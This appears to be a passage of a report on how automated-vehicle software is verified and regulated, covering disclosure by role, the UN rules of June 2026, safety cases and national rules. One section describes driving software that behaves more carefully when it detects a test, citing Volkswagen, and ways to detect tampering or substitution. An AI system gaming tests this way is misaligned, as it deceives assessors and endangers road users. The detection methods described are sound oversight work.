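Consumers who can't check a rating have to trust whoever produced it. This is already true of NCAP ratings, and few buyers would repeat the calculation even if they could. Their trust is reasonable if independent experts can repeat it for them, which requires the service to publish its method, settings and detailed results. It would also help if owners could run the test at home. If a service gave a car an SKD of 6.7 and several owners got about 5.7 on the same test, the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance.

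Testers who can't see the settings may not notice when someone misuses them. In Ang and Kurniawati's experiment, changing one penalty in a planning program cut the average distance from 8.0 to 4.2. The York scheme's automatic certifier is meant to catch such changes, but someone who can alter the assessment software may be able to alter the certifier too. If people inspect both only once a year, a service that rates 20 cars a day could issue 7,300 ratings before anyone noticed the tampering.

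Testers can reduce this risk without seeing the settings. They could test a reference car with a known score every morning and investigate if the score changes. The daily test wouldn't reveal a change that favours only one maker's cars. To detect that, the service could compare a fingerprint of the software and settings with the certified one before each test. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code.

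The maker could also submit software that differs from what its customers' cars run. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently in official tests, show that a company may have a motive to do this. The assessor's best safeguard is to take the software from an ordinary customer's car, or to compare that software's fingerprint with the submitted copy's. But a dishonest maker could program its cars to report a false fingerprint. Even an honest maker's files might not match, because companies often convert their neural networks to run on a vehicle's computer.

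The tester can then feed sensor recordings from customers' cars into the submitted copy and check whether it produces the same steering and braking commands as the cars did. If the two versions differ in at least 1 in 100 situations, 300 randomly chosen recordings have a 95% chance of including a difference. The maker has to provide access to those recordings and commands but can keep the code and weights secret.

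None of these comparisons would expose software that is identical everywhere but drives more carefully when it detects a test. Exposing that requires comparing test behaviour with driving on public roads, as in the Volkswagen case.

### What each role must see

The first six roles in the table come from the York guidance. The requirements combine that guidance with the checks above and draw on the IEEE levels and the two crashes.

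| Role | Must see of the vehicle | Must see of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Its operating domain and software version | What the rating means, and which situations and version it covers |
| Tester | A working copy or the vehicle itself, with evidence that it matches customers' vehicles | The number of independent tests, the variance, and proof that the software and settings are the certified ones |
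| Testing engineer | Its type and operating domain | The effect of every adjustable setting |
| Certification authority | Evidence that the tested version is the one in use | The assessment code, settings and test records |
| Standardisation authority | Test results from many models, but no internals | How the software generates tests, and the statistics behind the rating |
| Developer | All of its own software, and the behaviour of suppliers' components | The full method, but not the particular tests in advance |
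| Company using a closed component | What the component guarantees, when it fails or switches off, and what each update changes | Tests of the component inside the complete vehicle |
| Fleet operator | Its operating domain, maintenance needs, known faults and logs | Whether the test conditions match the fleet's routes and staffing |
| Insurer | Its mileage and crash history, plus logs for disputed claims | A failure rate with its margin of error |
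| Crash investigator | Original recordings, the software's decisions and reasons, and what remote staff saw; the code if these don't explain the crash | Earlier tests of the same version, including failures |
| Court | The records or code that bear on the dispute, with an expert to interpret them | The method, the assessor's access and who paid for the work |
| Bystander | That it is autonomous, who operates it and what it records | A public summary of the results and their limits |

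## What regulators require manufacturers to disclose

A tester, buyer or crash investigator can examine a vehicle's internal workings only if its maker agrees or the law requires the maker to allow it. What the law requires depends largely on how a government decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to sell, which it can do by judging the vehicle's performance in set tests or the maker's evidence and working methods.

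Manufacturers have to disclose very little when regulators rely on fixed tests. If a rule requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, anyone with the car and a test track can check it. US federal vehicle standards take this form because federal law requires them to be objective. But an automated car encounters far more situations than a rule can list, and its developers can tune it to those the rule does list. The EU's regulation on automated driving cites the complexity of these systems as the reason for supplementing tests with documents in which the manufacturer must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

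Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such a requirement concrete. Lawmakers can set metrics and checklists that a "safe enough" system must satisfy, or they can define "safety" and "risk" precisely. Definitions give manufacturers more freedom, but an authority then has to judge an argument instead of reading a measurement.

### The two UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two rules on automated driving that have largely the same technical content but become law in different ways.

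UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and small four-wheeled vehicles. It isn't in force yet, but the United Nations will treat it as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object by the end of January 2027. Even if it is adopted, it won't bind a country that objected.

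Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start its national process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't. The June vote therefore doesn't require American carmakers to disclose anything. The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, but expects the regulation to influence them.

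Both rules rely more on processes and evidence than on fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts depended more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

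The rules include requirements for driving, such as not causing collisions and detecting and responding to whatever matters for the driving task, but Sidley notes that they set no numerical thresholds. The general standard is that the system should be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers should explain how they determine and apply this standard, and no single approach is presumed to be better than the others. One maker might compare its crash rate with that of local drivers, while another might compare its braking in simulated emergencies with a model of an attentive driver. An authority could find both arguments reasonable and still be unable to tell which car is safer.

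### The evidence a maker has to produce

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to keep its vehicles safe, from development until they leave service. It covers who is responsible for safety decisions and how the company identifies hazards, controls its suppliers and handles software changes. Independent auditors check it periodically. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, complains that the text doesn't specify how often audits take place or what qualifications the auditors need.

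The safety case is the main document. It's a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless shuttle in a pedestrian area. Its safety case might be built like this:

1. The main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on its route.
2. The argument is that the shuttle detects every pedestrian at least 20 metres away, can stop within 8 metres at its top speed, and stops by itself if a sensor fails.
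3. The evidence consists of 3,000 simulated crossings, 200 crossings on a track, brake measurements and an analysis of sensor faults.

An assessor can challenge each step. The 20-metre claim can't be true of a child hidden behind a parked van. The brake measurements may come from a new shuttle on a dry road. The lidar may have been clean in every test, so the assessor should ask who cleans it in service and how often. A test with a dummy would be unlikely to raise that question.

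The rules also call for an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance points out that they don't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and it wants them to allow internal reviewers who are sufficiently separate from the development team. It also asks who is responsible if a reviewer approves a safety case and the vehicle then turns out to be dangerous.

Makers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Before they can rely on a simulator, they have to show that its results are credible and explain its limits, which addresses the reality gap. The Alliance considers the requirements far too detailed because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation. It would prefer authorities to examine how reliable the simulator's results are.

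An authority can then run its own confirmatory tests, but it doesn't have to. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how assessors should choose these tests (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Assessors may consider the maker's description of the system, its safety concept and the claims in its safety case. They can test inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it, including in simulation. If an authority uses the maker's simulator, its tests will reproduce any errors in that simulator. The tests also can't establish a low failure rate. By the zero-failure bound, 20 independent tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in such tests is below about 14%.

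Another proposal in the same set would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any crash in its own road tests or in a confirmatory test. If the system contributed to the crash, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. A crash in an outside test could therefore lead the manufacturer to disclose internal information about why the vehicle failed.

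After approval, manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports, and describe broader trends in periodic reports. The Alliance thinks some of the reporting thresholds are too low. An injury counts if the person receives medical attention, which the Alliance fears could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. A crash counts if the vehicle has to be towed, but minor sensor damage can make an automated car undrivable.

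Authorities would also like warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission tested some on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time and the time to collision about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. These measures are promising for in-service monitoring, but they may work less well for automated cars, which may not crash in the same ways as human drivers.

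### Access to documents, logs and code

Under the UN rules, an authority assesses the manufacturer's safety case, audits its safety management system, evaluates its test environments and receives its incident reports. Sidley reports that manufacturers must also make the safety data stored in their vehicles retrievable through an electronic interface, in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret it. Investigators would depend less on a company's own viewing software, which Exponent had to use in the Cruise investigation.

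Routine disclosure doesn't appear to include source code or network weights. The Alliance objects at length that the rules could expose trade secrets, including design choices, validation methods, supplier relationships and the root causes of incidents. It probably would have mentioned code and weights too if manufacturers had to hand them over. An authority that doubts a claim can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, and an audit might cover particular pieces of code.

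Authorities also distinguish between documents they receive and documents they may only inspect. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, the manufacturer submits a formal set of documents with its application but keeps its confidential analyses, which the authority can examine at the manufacturer's premises. An inspector who visits for a few days can check whether an analysis exists and seems sensible, but will find it much harder to repeat the work.

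The drafters are still dealing with several gaps. In a September 2026 paper, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle it goes into. A supplier could then have its system assessed once for several models, but they warn that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Uber's use of Volvo's closed safety components raised similar problems.

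End-to-end systems present a different difficulty, because regulators may not understand them even with full access. In October 2026, Japan told the drafting group that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the main issues first and then considering special requirements. If a vehicle hits a dummy in a confirmatory test, its maker could give the authority every weight in the network and still be unable to provide a convincing root-cause analysis.

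### National rules for automated vehicles

The United States has no federal regulation on the safety of automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the ordinary federal standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects once vehicles are on the road. States set their own conditions for testing. The main federal disclosure duty is an NHTSA order to report certain crashes within five days and others monthly. NHTSA describes these crashes as a primary source of information about potential defects. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) described changes that simplify the reports to reduce the burden on companies.

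A US maker can therefore sell an automated vehicle without first submitting a safety case to the federal government. NHTSA has considered asking for more on a voluntary basis. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a proposed programme in which the agency would evaluate and oversee participating companies' vehicles. The agency is also collecting comments from July 2026 to July 2027 for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management.

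The European Union has required approval before sale for longer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and requires makers to have a safety management system. The ETSC, a road-safety organisation, criticised the draft for letting makers define their own acceptance criteria, subject to the authorities' approval. It argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and makers should show they meet it.

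In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle for self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act requires a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, and makes it a crime for the company to mislead the government about safety. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. A framework by TRL, a British transport research organisation, shows how disclosure might work. Under it, the regulator sets minimum requirements for monitoring vehicles in use, the manufacturer explains in its safety case what further monitoring its arguments depend on, and the approval authority audits whether the manufacturer can carry it out.

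China supported the UN rules and is writing its own national regulation. Its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that this regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### A rule for other robots

Small delivery robots and warehouse robots fall outside the vehicle categories in Regulation No. 185. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers many such machines, including mobile ones that work without constant human control. Manufacturers must prepare technical documentation on how the machine meets the safety requirements. National authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they give reasons and need it to check compliance.

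This provision gives a clearer right to see code than anything Sidley or the Alliance describes in the UN rules for cars. It suits a hand-written program that stops a robot arm when someone opens a gate, but it may be less useful for a neural network that recognises people, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the provision doesn't mention by name.

Separate proposals cover vehicles that fall between the two groups, such as slow driverless shuttles. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, recommended that manufacturers of these vehicles submit a safety case report to the regulator. It advised against prescriptive rules because the technology was changing quickly and the industry had no standard method of proving safety.

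### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters argue that safety cases cover hazards that no practical set of tests would reveal. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is some evidence for this, since no test of the car would have shown that the company supervised its operators poorly. An auditor could have asked how Uber knew that its operators were watching the road. A manufacturer also has to state its assumptions in a safety case, such as clean sensors or a working connection to remote staff, so an authority can check them after approval.

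Critics reply that an authority that reads a safety case still depends on the maker's account. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warns that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants independent experts to verify the claims and makers to report the miles their systems drive, since crash counts alone can't show how safe a system is. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle and driver licensing in US states, also wants third-party review, as well as public summaries that leave out trade secrets. Those summaries would let the public see more of the assessment without giving more access to the vehicle's internal workings.

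Carmakers accept safety cases but oppose a review before vehicles are sold in the United States. The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as envisaged under the UN rules, and that reviews could delay technology that saves lives. If it's right about capacity, the critics' worry becomes more serious, because an authority that can't assess the argument properly may check only that the document is complete. The Alliance also fears that people suing a carmaker could use its safety analyses as evidence, and this fear may lead companies to write less candid safety cases.

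Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the fire hazard behind the accident. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee that a safety case is sound, particularly if the reviewer shares the maker's assumptions.

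Volkswagen and Cruise have also misled authorities outright, and an independent road test first exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions. These cases support black-box tests by independent assessors, which Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan propose and have shown to be feasible on a commercial car. The public seems to want such tests. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. The survey doesn't show how well such a test would work.

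Independent tests can't replace the safety case, because an authority can run only a limited number of them and they reveal little about maintenance, staffing or the next software update. There is no direct evidence yet of how well the UN approach works, since authorities can't approve vehicles under Regulation No. 185 until it comes into force. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the rules already allow confirmatory tests. The outcome will depend on whether authorities use these tests, choose the situations themselves and test a vehicle like the ones customers get.

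Confirmatory tests are most informative when the safety case contains predictions that the tests can contradict. Euro NCAP similarly checks makers' predictions against its own sample of tests. Suppose the shuttle's maker predicts that it will always stop at least 3 metres from a pedestrian who crosses in front of it. The authority stages ten crossings that the maker hasn't seen, and the shuttle stops about 1 metre away each time. These results show that the maker doesn't understand how its own vehicle brakes, even though the shuttle hit no one and would have done well on a pass/fail test. The authority therefore has good reason to ask for the logs.
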